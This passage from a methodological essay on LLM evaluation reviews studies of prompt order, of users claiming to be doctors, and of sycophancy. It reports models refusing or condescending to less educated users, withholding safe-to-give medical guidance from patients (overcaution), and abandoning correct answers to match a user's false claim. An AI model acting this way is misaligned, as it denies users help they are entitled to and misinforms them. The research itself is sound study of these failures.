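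For the three other models that lost accuracy, the POPE gap was between 2 and 6 points. That range is probably a better estimate for an ordinary yes/no test than the 14.72-point gap from multiple-choice reading. Gemma-3-27B showed no reliable difference, possibly because it was the largest of the five models or because it was the only one in which image tokens attend to both earlier and later image tokens.

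Abhinandan and colleagues also tested which inputs Qwen3-VL's answers depend on, using 250 yes/no items. When the image came first, blocking the final token's direct access to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its access to the image had no effect. When the question came first, blocking access to the question had almost no effect, while blocking access to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. In this second order, the question influenced how the model encoded the image, but the model made little direct use of the question when it answered.

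Ok and Lee found almost the reverse. Their question-first models relied on the question and options and made little use of the passage, whereas Qwen3-VL relied on the image and made little use of the question. Nobody seems to have shown which happens with yes/no questions about a text, but an evaluator can check. If the model makes little use of the passage, its question-first score will be close to its score with no passage. If it makes little use of the question, it will tend to give the same answer to opposite questions about one passage, such as whether the pulmonary arteries carry oxygen-rich blood and whether they carry oxygen-poor blood.

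*Represented but misread* (November 2026) examines why models got worse at a reading task with two possible answers after they were trained to follow instructions. The decline persisted when the question came before the text. The researchers swapped internal states between the original and trained models and found that states before, within and after the text all contributed to the difference. They didn't compare accuracy between the two orders, so the result can't show which is better for yes/no items.

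### Putting the question in twice

If each order makes the model process one part of the prompt before it has read the other, repeating a part is an obvious remedy. Abhinandan and colleagues put the question both before and after the image, which raised Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score from 27.0% to 35.0%, matching the ordinary image-first prompt, and made the prompt only about 1% longer. Adding up to 120 tokens of filler after the question made no difference, and a short reminder after the image recovered much less of the loss than the full question did. On Qwen2.5-VL, repeating the question recovered only part of the loss.

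With text, repeating the question seems to add nothing if one copy already follows the passage. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets. Putting the question both before and after the passage, rather than only after it, lowered accuracy by less than one point on average across the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the question three or five times made no significant difference either.

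These two findings are compatible. A full copy of the question helps when it comes after the passage or image, and a passage-first prompt already has one there. The reading study didn't test prompts with the question only at the start, so it can't show how much a second copy would help those prompts.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt so that each part of the second copy could draw on every other part in the first. They tested seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. When the models did not use reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. Their threshold was loose (*p* < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

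Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated version gave no improvement, so the extra length didn't cause the gains from repetition. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it, as causal attention would predict. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition produced five gains, one loss and 22 ties.

None of the benchmarks in that study includes questions about a supplied passage, so the size of the gain on BoolQ is unknown. Repetition also changes what the evaluation measures, because few users paste their message twice. A score from repeated prompts may be higher than the accuracy those users would get.

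### Other order effects in closed models

Gemini's gap shows that closed commercial models can be sensitive to where the passage goes. Most other evidence on closed models concerns the order of items within a prompt. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on tasks that included comparing two sentences, choosing the better of two answers and picking the most relevant passage. They shuffled the sentences, answers or passages and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

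The sentence comparison task is the closest to a yes/no item, because the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Swapping the two sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.74 to 0.72 and left GPT-4o mini's at 0.67. The zero-shot losses were larger when the models chose between two answers (0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini) or among several passages (0.49 to 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4o mini).

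Guan and colleagues attribute the larger losses to longer inputs, but these tasks also require the model to choose between competing texts, which the sentence comparison does not. Evaluators whose items contain several passages should therefore keep the order of the passages constant, as well as the position of the question.

### Choosing an order and reporting it

A good default order for a general yes/no evaluation is the passage, then the question, then the instruction to answer yes or no. The available evidence mostly favours this order, which seldom does much harm when it doesn't help. It also matches most of the T0 templates for BoolQ, which makes scores easier to compare with earlier work.

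A test of a particular product should put the passage and question in the same order as the product does. If an application sends the user's question before the retrieved documents, a passage-first score could make the application look better than it is. A developer who can change the application can try repeating the question after the documents, but should score that version separately as a new template.

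Every model in a comparison needs the same order, and that order can change which model scores higher. On NaturalBench, Gemma-3-27B led Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 13 points with the question first and trailed it by about 5 with the image first. Reporting only one of these results would mislead anyone whose prompts used the other order.

A pilot of a few hundred items is worth running before the full evaluation, with each item in three versions: passage first, question first and no passage. Everything else, including the reasoning setting, should stay the same. The version without a passage shows how much the model can answer from memory or from patterns in the questions. Clark and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on BoolQ scored 64.48% from the question alone, barely above the 62.17% for always answering "yes". A current model may score much higher because its training data probably covers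 the public facts that BoolQ asks about. If it scores nearly as well without the passage as with it, the benchmark is a poor test of passage order.

The share of "yes" answers in each order will show whether a low score comes from the model giving the same answer to every question. This remains uncertain for the MedGemma tests on truncated passages. If the two orders produce different scores, the evaluator should report both, even if the main table uses only one.

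The published method should include the full template, since "zero-shot with the passage" could describe either order. An adequate note, with invented figures, might read: "For all models, the prompt gave the passage, then the question, then 'Answer yes or no', and the models answered without reasoning. On 500 items, putting the question first lowered accuracy by 3 points, raised the share of yes answers by 5 points and changed 9% of answers."

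## Adding "I'm a doctor" when the user states no opinion

A user might write "I'm a doctor" and then ask whether all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood, without hinting at an answer. If adding "I'm a doctor" changes the model's answer, sycophancy can't be the reason. A prompt in which the user also asserts a wrong answer is a different test, because the model can then agree with the user.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adding "I'm a doctor" alone changes accuracy on yes/no questions. The closest experiments add a longer biography, rewrite the whole question in a clinician's voice, or measure the length of the reply. They give little reason to expect that claiming expertise makes answers more accurate, but in them some models refuse more often, or leave more out, when the user seems uneducated or writes as a patient.

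### Correct, wrong and refused

A stated identity can change whether the model answers, whether its answer is correct, and how much information the model gives the user. A single accuracy figure combines the first two effects. The following results for 100 items are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Stated identity | 84 | 6 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, but the model also refuses more questions. Among the questions it answers, accuracy rises slightly, from 90/98 (92%) to 84/90 (93%). Someone who saw only the 84% might conclude that the model knew less.

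Evaluators can't measure how much a model tells the user if the model may reply only "yes" or "no". They have to allow free text and check each reply against a list of points it should contain.

### Biographies and correct answers

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. They asked each question with a short user biography before it and again without one. They presented the work at a conference in January 2026, so coverage such as MIT News' *Study* is much newer than the models.

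One user biography describes Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another describes Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third describes Alexei, who comes from a Russian village and writes in broken English. On TruthfulQA, Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude clearly did worse for less educated users, the evidence of a decline was weaker for Llama 3, and GPT-4's small drops in accuracy were not significant.

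Jimmy and Alexei differ from Dr Williams in spelling, grammar and hobbies as well as education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the more and less educated versions of a user had the same hobbies and wrote in very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
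|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

With the language matched, GPT-4 showed no significant differences, so its losses in the first experiment may have come from how the biographies were written. Claude still did significantly worse for the less educated users from both countries, and its SciQ score fell by 26 points for the less educated user from Iran.

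A biography needs a control, because comparing one biography with none can't isolate the effect of education. Every biography lowered Llama 3's score on SciQ and raised it on TruthfulQA. On SciQ, the score fell by 14 points for the less educated American and by 21 points for the more educated American, so the 14-point drop alone isn't evidence of a penalty for having little education.

Signs of expertise did not consistently improve scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also adapted the biographies of real PhD students. GPT-4 scored between 79% and 81% on TruthfulQA with these biographies, compared with 81% without one. Claude's scores ranged from 72% for an Iranian woman to 82% for a Chinese man, compared with 78% without a biography. The students were in computational linguistics, so this test is closer to stating an irrelevant profession than to saying "I'm a doctor" before a medical question.

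### Refusals and replies in the user's voice

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from more educated foreigners, so neither trait had much effect without the other. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

This study counted refusals against accuracy, so they explain some of Claude's lower scores. It is unclear how much they explain, because the paper averages refusals over both tests and over groups of users.

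The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them. In some of the printed examples, though, Claude may have been speaking as the user instead of to the user. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The prompt contained only the biography followed by the question, so Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play. If so, some of its wrong answers could be imitations of what a villager might know. Searching the saved replies for passages in the user's voice would show how often this happened.

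No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The three models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how a model released this year would behave.

### Longer replies for anyone who gives an identity

The opening closest to a bare "I'm a doctor" is "As a physician, I need to know:", from a study of reply length. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless medical questions, each alone and after each of three openings. The other two openings introduced the user as a pharmacology researcher or as a patient with a new prescription.

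Replies averaged 188 words when the user gave no introduction, 259 for the patient, and 268 for both the physician and the researcher. Replies to the physician were not detectably longer than replies to the patient, so medical expertise doesn't explain the extra length. The study had no neutral opening for comparison, so identity may not explain it either. A sentence such as "I was reading about this yesterday" might lengthen the replies just as much.

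Sadi and colleagues predicted that experts would get fewer safety warnings and tested this with 50 other questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of replies to users who gave no introduction, 94.4% for users who claimed to be physicians and 89.6% for those who claimed to be researchers, so the prediction failed. Users who introduced themselves as patients got warnings in 99.2% of replies, but their introduction mentions a new prescription even when the question is about ladders, and that mention could itself prompt caution.

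The same study marked 1,420 answers to factual questions as right or wrong, but none of those questions stated the user's identity. Adding the opening in which the user claims to be a physician would have directly tested whether that claim affects accuracy.

### Clinical advice for patients and physicians

Larger differences appear when the correct advice is something a cautious model might avoid giving. Gringras (2026) wrote 60 clinical scenarios of this kind for *IatroBench* and tested six models on them. For 22 of the scenarios, the same case had two versions, one from a patient asking for help and one from a physician asking about a patient. Each model answered each version ten times.

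The main measure, omission harm, scores what a reply leaves out, from 0 (the reply gives the user a workable plan) to 4 (a complete refusal). For each scenario, Gringras, a physician, also listed four to eight actions that a good reply should cover and marked in advance which ones conflict with safety training. For example, giving a schedule for reducing a sedative conflicts with it, but warning that it is dangerous to stop suddenly does not.

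The last two columns show how many percentage points more of these actions the models covered for physicians than for patients.

| Model | Omission harm, patient | Omission harm, physician | Gain on colliding actions | Gain on other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.53 | 2.15 | 19.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 18.1 | 0.3 |
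| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.15 | 0.85 | 3.8 | −0.7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.78 | 8.6 | −3.7 |
| All five | 1.38 | 1.00 | 13.1 | 1.7 |

Omission harm is on average 0.38 lower in the physician version. All five models show a gap in this direction, but none shows it in more than 12 of the 22 pairs. Coverage rose by 13.1 points on the colliding actions and only 1.7 on the rest, from which Gringras concludes that safety training leads models to withhold information from patients that the models are able to provide.

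Claude Opus 4.6 has the widest gap but fits that conclusion less well than the average does, because its coverage of the other actions rose by 12.1 points, almost as much as its coverage of the colliding ones. The physician version seems to have produced fuller answers in general, and the asker's identity is only one possible reason.

The two versions also differ in vocabulary, pronouns and kind of question, so the gap of 0.38 measures the combined effect of all these changes. In a smaller follow-up on five of the pairs, other signs of knowledge or professional standing had a similar effect on most of the models, so the gap isn't specific to doctors.

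Gringras chose scenarios in which medical guidance and safety training conflict, and kept only those that had caused trouble for several models in pilot runs. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it probably widens the gap, and the results can't show how often ordinary users would encounter these failures.

The average excludes GPT-5.2 because a filter removed 33.2% of its replies to physicians and none to patients. Counting the removed replies as complete refusals gives GPT-5.2 a gap of 0.52 in the opposite direction, and including it would lower the average to about 0.23. Excluding it makes sense in a study of what models have learned to withhold, but an evaluator choosing a product for doctors should include it because doctors would receive the empty replies.

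Claude Opus 4.6 did the main scoring, including for its own replies, so Gringras repeated the analysis without Opus's replies and with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The gap shrank to 0.27 but still favoured physicians in 18 of the 22 pairs, which makes the direction of the result more certain than its size.

Omission scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. In a sample of 540 replies, Gemini 3 Flash gave a perfect omission score to 81.5% of those in which Opus had found something missing. A judge may score a polite, on-topic reply as complete even if it leaves the user with no plan. A checklist of specific points makes that mistake less likely.

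People can reasonably disagree about whether a model should treat physicians and patients alike. A physician can monitor the patient, while a patient who follows the same instructions alone takes a greater risk. Gringras answers that the patients in these scenarios have no doctor available, so a refusal leaves them with no help. The term "omission harm" is accurate only if this answer is right, but the measured difference doesn't depend on it.

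### Whether physicians gain or patients lose

IatroBench doesn't include a version of each case that leaves out who is asking, so it can't show whether physicians get more help than usual or patients get less. Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) included one in *Who's Asking?*. They took 5,107 questions from an online community for people recovering from opioid addiction, removed the personal details, and had a model rewrite each question in the voice of a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner. Five models answered all the versions.

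| Version | Change in guidance | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No role | – | 8% |
| Patient | −15% | 15% |
| Caregiver | −23% | 9% |
| Practitioner | about +1% | 5% |

In this study, practitioners got about as much guidance as an anonymous user, while patients and caregivers got less. Replies to patients contained more emotional support and were easier to read, which some patients may have preferred.

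An automatic classifier measured how much guidance the answers gave, but nobody checked whether the guidance was correct. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 38% of the patients' questions, while GPT-4o refused at most 3% of any version. The rewritten questions contain personal stories and emotional language, so this experiment also changes more than the user's role.

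### Small differences on low-risk questions

The differences are much smaller when the question carries little risk. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk health questions on topics such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine. They asked each in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with signs of high or low health literacy, such as correct or missing medical terms. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered all the questions.

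Signs of low health literacy made the replies 0.117 points less informative on a five-point scale. Colloquial language made almost no difference (0.003 points). Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the 230 replies they checked, so the way people wrote apparently didn't affect accuracy on these questions.

The users in this test never stated a profession, but some prompts cited an authority with phrases such as "According to ADA guidelines". In English, this made the replies slightly less informative.

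Other studies have found larger effects from writing style. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models about 191,000 versions of real requests for writing help, and the least fluent versions got substantially worse replies. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when a case is retold in the patient's own voice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered clinically irrelevant parts of patients' messages, and the models' treatment recommendations changed and became less accurate. An evaluator measuring the effect of a stated profession therefore has to keep the writing style the same.

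### Telling the model to be a doctor

Evidence about personas assigned to the model, such as "You are a doctor", doesn't show what happens when the user claims to be a doctor. The effects of these personas on accuracy are also inconsistent. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU in all four subject categories.

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models the role of an emergency physician or nurse. The models had to decide whether a patient should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or go to an emergency department. The roles raised accuracy by about 20 points on 1,466 patients who had come to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or a similar attack, but often lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

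A model that simply chose "emergency" more often would show the same pattern if most of the first group needed emergency care and most of the second didn't. The roles could then change the scores without improving the model's medical judgement, much as a tendency to answer "yes" can. Comparing how often the models chose "emergency" with and without the role would show how much of the effect this explains.

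Assigned roles can also lead to refusals, although the task matters more than the role. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models roles defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models refused to judge whether a text was offensive 14.68% of the time on average. They refused only 1.37% of the time when deciding whether one sentence followed from another, a task similar to answering a yes/no question about a passage. Almost all of those refusals came from two Llama 2 models. Refusals are therefore likely to be rare in a test like BoolQ but more common in one on sensitive topics.

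### Building a matched pair

A matched pair is two prompts that share the same facts and writing style but differ in one sentence. For the artery item, only the opening changes, while the passage, the question and the instruction to answer yes or no stay the same.

| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| No opening | |
| Neutral | I have a question. |
| Unrelated profession | I'm an architect. |
| Relevant profession | I'm a doctor. |

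Writing *A* for accuracy under each version, the total effect of adding "I'm a doctor" splits into three parts:

*A*(doctor) − *A*(none) = [*A*(neutral) − *A*(none)] + [*A*(architect) − *A*(neutral)] + [*A*(doctor) − *A*(architect)]

The first part is the effect of adding any sentence, the second is the effect of naming a profession, and the third is the effect of saying "doctor" instead of "architect". Without the two middle versions, an evaluator could attribute an effect to a particular identity when any opening would have had it, which is an easy mistake to make with Llama 3's SciQ scores. The same subtraction works for refusals, the yes-rate and the length of free-text replies.

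Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a similar control. After each of 2,000 work-related questions, they added "For reference, I am" and either the relevant profession or one from another field. They then measured how strongly three small models represented the user as an expert. To do this, they averaged the models' internal states over sentences written by a supposed expert and over sentences written by a supposed novice, and took the difference, **e**. The score for a new prompt with internal state **h** is

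*E* = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

For nearly every profession, the score was higher when the user's work matched the topic of the question. Small models therefore distinguish a doctor from an architect who asks about medicine. Adding **e** to the internal states of two of the models also made their replies harder to read. Fuentes and Mueller didn't measure whether the replies were correct, so a model might detect expertise and still give everyone the same answer.

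The words "doctor" and "architect" could also affect answers differently for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as how often each word appears near medical text. Testing both professions on both subjects helps rule this out. These figures are invented.

| | Medical questions | Building questions |
|---|---|---|
| I'm a doctor | 84% | 79% |
| I'm an architect | 82% | 81% |

Accuracy in each field is two points higher when the user claims expertise in that field than when they claim it in the other, as expected if claiming relevant expertise has an effect. If accuracy were two points higher for the doctor in both columns, the word "doctor" would be raising it regardless of the question's subject.

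Changing the question to "In adults, is all arterial blood oxygenated?" for the doctor would spoil the comparison by adding medical vocabulary and restricting the question to adults. "I'm a patient" is a poor control because it suggests that the user is ill. "Doctor" can also mean someone with a PhD, so "I'm a physician" is worth testing as a second version. Two or three unrelated professions are also worth testing, in case one has an unusual effect on the answers.

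The user's self-description should go in the same place in every prompt. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put the biography before the question, while Fuentes and Mueller put the profession after it. Because of causal attention, a profession given after the question can't affect how the model encodes the question. If a product stores facts about its users, the evaluator should put the profession where the product inserts it.

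The yes/no test shows whether opening with "I'm a doctor" changes the answer or causes a refusal. To find out whether the model also tells users who say this more, the evaluator can ask the same low-risk questions again without requiring a yes or no answer. Someone who can't see the opening should then mark each reply against a list of points written in advance. For the artery question, the list might include the pulmonary arteries, where they run and why their blood is low in oxygen.

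## Adding "I'm a doctor" when the user also asserts an answer

Suppose a user writes "I'm a doctor, and I'm sure all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood" before asking the artery question. The prompt now contains a wrong answer as well as a profession. If the model would otherwise have said "no" but now says "yes", it has changed its answer to match the user's, which is sycophancy.

In the largest medical test of this kind, models gave in to a self-described physician more often than to a layperson. But the physician also sounded more confident and cited a different source, so it is still unclear how much the claimed profession itself matters.

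### Why a credential might change the answer

Doctors are right about medicine more often than most people, so a model could favor the user's answer because a doctor's claim is better evidence. The credential could also work as social pressure, if the model has learned from human writing that people back down before someone of higher status. Training on people's ratings of replies could also have this effect, if the raters preferred replies that agreed with the user.

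If the credential is only evidence, probability theory shows how far it should move the model. Let *r* be the share of such claims that are right. For a yes/no question, if the user is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, then

odds of the claimed answer afterwards = odds before × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 80% and the user says "yes". If the user is a doctor and doctors are right 90% of the time, the odds of "yes" rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%, and the model should switch. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the probability of "yes" is 27%. If the model had been 99% sure of "no", the doctor's answer would raise the probability of "yes" to only 8%.

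Deferring to an expert is therefore reasonable when the model is unsure, or when the expert knows something the model can't, such as what an examination of the patient showed. In an evaluation with a reference answer, switching to a false claim is still scored as an error. Neither reason for deferring applies when the prompt includes a passage that settles the question, as in the artery item.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of the behaviour in 13 versions of open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured how far a claim moves a model even if the answer doesn't change:

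gap = log *P*(model's own answer) − log *P*(claimed answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

If a claim moves the two probabilities from 80% and 10% to 50% and 40%, the gap falls from 2.08 to 0.22. The push is 1.86, but the answer stays the same.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. This fits the idea that models learn whose claims to trust from ordinary text. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models largely kept their answers, while every chat version, which had been trained further, gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In one model family this happened before any training on raters' preferences, so their liking for agreement can't be the whole cause.

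### 1.2 million trials with a false medical claim

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. A model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a licensed physician checked them. As a result, the researchers replaced seven questions, including one whose "false" claim, that red meat is a dietary source of iron, was true.

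The user was a layperson, a medical student, a nurse or a physician, and cited no evidence, one invented study or several invented sources. The user asserted an answer either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, either did or didn't contain the verified answer. This gives 48 conditions (4 × 3 × 2 × 2). Five open-weight models answered every question ten times in each condition, for 1.2 million trials.

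The table shows how often each model gave in, in per cent.

| Model | Claim with question, layperson | Claim with question, physician | Claim after answer, layperson | Claim after answer, physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.07 | 6.27 | 7.35 | 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.20 | 3.21 | 7.15 | 10.56 |
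| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 3.81 | 4.22 | 9.78 | 20.81 |
| All five | 2.01 | 2.91 | 5.05 | 9.01 |

Adding "I'm a doctor" raised the overall rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 0.9 points when the user asserted it with the question, and by 4 points when the user asserted it after the model had answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the user's answer less than 1% of the time in both settings. It also judged every model's responses, including its own, though its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 480 trials.

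Ping and colleagues emphasise odds ratios. The odds of a language model giving in to a physician were 1.83 times those for a layperson when the claim came with the question, and 2.62 times when it came after the answer. The raw rates in the table give only about 1.5 and 1.9. The published figures are higher because they come from a mixed-effects model, which compares roles within the same question and language model.

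For example, suppose that saying "I'm a doctor" doubles the odds that the model gives in on each of two questions, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% on one and from 90% to about 95% on the other. The average rate rises only from 45% to 47%, which is an odds ratio of 1.1. Neither odds ratio measures how many times as often the model gave in, so readers also need the raw rates.

Sycophancy depended more on the question than on the model. With the claim in the first message, a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average had 67 times the odds of producing sycophancy, while a model one standard deviation more vulnerable had 3.2 times the odds. When the claim came after the model had answered, the odds ratios were 16 and 5.6. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but on 1.8% to 5.5% of trials in the other categories. Not knowing the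 answer can't fully explain the higher rate, because models still gave in on 13.7% of those trials when the system prompt contained the verified answer. Two evaluators could therefore measure very different rates for the same model if they chose different questions.

### What else changed with the profession

The layperson's claim always began "I read online that", and the physician's always began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that". The layperson is repeating something from an unreliable source, perhaps without believing it, while the physician personally vouches for the claim. Profession, source and confidence all change together, so the odds ratios can't isolate the effect of profession.

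The other two roles suggest that the phrasing matters. The medical student says "In my medical coursework I learned that", and the nurse practitioner says "In my clinical experience as a nurse practitioner, I've found that". Models adopted the student's answer more often, although only the nurse practitioner is a qualified clinician. The rates were 2.98% for the student and 2.24% for the nurse practitioner when the claim came with the question, and 8.15% and 5.77% when it came after the model had answered. In the second setting, Mistral and Qwen2.5 also adopted the student's answer more often than the physician's. One explanation is that coursework sounds more reliable than personal experience.

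More trials wouldn't remove this problem. The 95% interval for the physician's odds ratio after an answer is narrow, from 2.53 to 2.73, but it comes from comparing one sentence with one other. The study also had no version without a role, so the gap might come from distrust of things read online instead of trust in physicians.

The result for invented evidence has a similar weakness. Invented evidence raised sycophancy when it came with the question but lowered it when it came after an answer. In the second setting, the user's tone changed along with the evidence. The user who cites nothing says "I don't think that's right", while the one who cites several sources says "I have to strongly disagree".

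### Giving in before and after an answer

Models gave sycophantic replies on 2.53% of trials when the user's false claim came with the question and on 6.99% when it followed a correct answer. These rates measure different events, because the first counts any reply that matches the false claim, even if the model would have made the same mistake unprompted. The second counts only reversals of a correct first answer.

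The judge's instructions also differ. When the user makes the claim along with the question, a reply counts as sycophantic only if it adopts the claim. When the user makes the claim after the model has answered, a reply also counts if it substantially retreats from the correct position. This broader criterion raises the rate for claims made after an answer by an unknown amount.

A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answers correctly without any claim, and apply the same criterion in both settings. Yao and colleagues came close to this with multiple-choice questions. When "I think the answer is" and a wrong option came before the question, chat models followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the items they had answered correctly without it. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61% to 100% of the items they had answered correctly.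 The direction of Ping and colleagues' result is therefore probably real, although the rates vary widely with the models and the format.

### Separating expertise from confidence

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, varied expertise and confidence separately. They gave 14 open models about 42,600 short factual questions, mostly trivia and school science. The user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area or not an expert, then added "I think the answer is" and a right or wrong answer. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the three expertise conditions.

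Whether the user was "very sure" or "not very sure" mattered more. Part of that effect may come from the wording, because "I am not very sure that the answer is yes" can be read as a hint that the answer is "no". Presenting the opinion as shared with the model ("We think the answer is") had the largest effect, lowering average accuracy by 29 points when the opinion was wrong. That version also asked "What do we think the answer is?", so the model may have interpreted its task as reporting the group's view.

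*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar result. Models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 points for any model. The gap between Ping and colleagues' layperson and physician after an answer was also about four points, but their raw rates give an odds ratio of 1.9, whereas a rise from 62% to 66% gives only 1.2.

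Confidence and source therefore probably account for a good part of the physician's effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "an expert in this area" is vaguer than "a board-certified physician" and few of the questions were medical.

Credentials can matter a lot when the user cites somebody else. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a hint to medical exam questions, saying that "a person who is" a first-year student, third-year student, chief resident or board-certified physician "thinks the answer is" a particular wrong option. The hints differed only in the person's rank. On questions that three small models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician version cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the first-year student version had almost no effect. The word "Hint" may have increased the effect,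 because exam hints are usually meant to help.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, by Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), varied both the expertise of cited physicians and the firmness of their opinion. The physicians were described as "novice" or "expert", and had either "ruled out" the correct answer or thought it "might not be" correct. The researchers tested five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three open ones. They report that firmness had the strongest effect and that expertise also mattered.

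The printed list of prompts casts some doubt on this because it labels "ruled out" as hedged and "might not be" as definitive, the reverse of the description in the methods. If the analysis used the labels in the list, the cautious wording did more harm. One prompt labelled as citing experienced physicians uses the word "novice", which makes it identical to the prompt it should be compared with. Checking the published code should settle both points. Every prompt also told the model to choose the answer "accordingly", so a model that followed the physicians was partly following instructions.

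Yao and colleagues found that a user who insisted on an answer moved models further than one who said it "might be" correct, but a professor or stranger who "insisted" generally moved them less than one who "said". They also tested sentences that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B". The mention alone produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Without this control, an evaluator could credit the professor with an effect that comes largely from repeating the letter.

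Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, compared eight versions of the same prompt on nine open models. Some versions expressed certainty, doubt or distress, one asked for reassurance, and another asked for an independent judgement. None mentioned a profession. For each item, the sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that produce different verdicts. If the model sides with the user in *j* of the eight versions, then

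score = *j*(8 − *j*) / 28

The score is 0 when all eight verdicts agree and reaches its maximum of 16/28, or 0.57, when they split evenly. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.23 on a set of subjective statements, so two randomly chosen versions gave different verdicts 23% of the time.

In a check on some of the items, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22 points, and asking for an independent judgement lowered it by 20. For several models, agreement was also high in the hedged version, "I may be wrong, but I think this statement is true". The neutral version doesn't say that the user believes the statement, so even a hedged opinion gives the model a user's view to agree with. The statements have no reference answers, so these results can show shifts in agreement but not a loss of accuracy.

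### Closed frontier models

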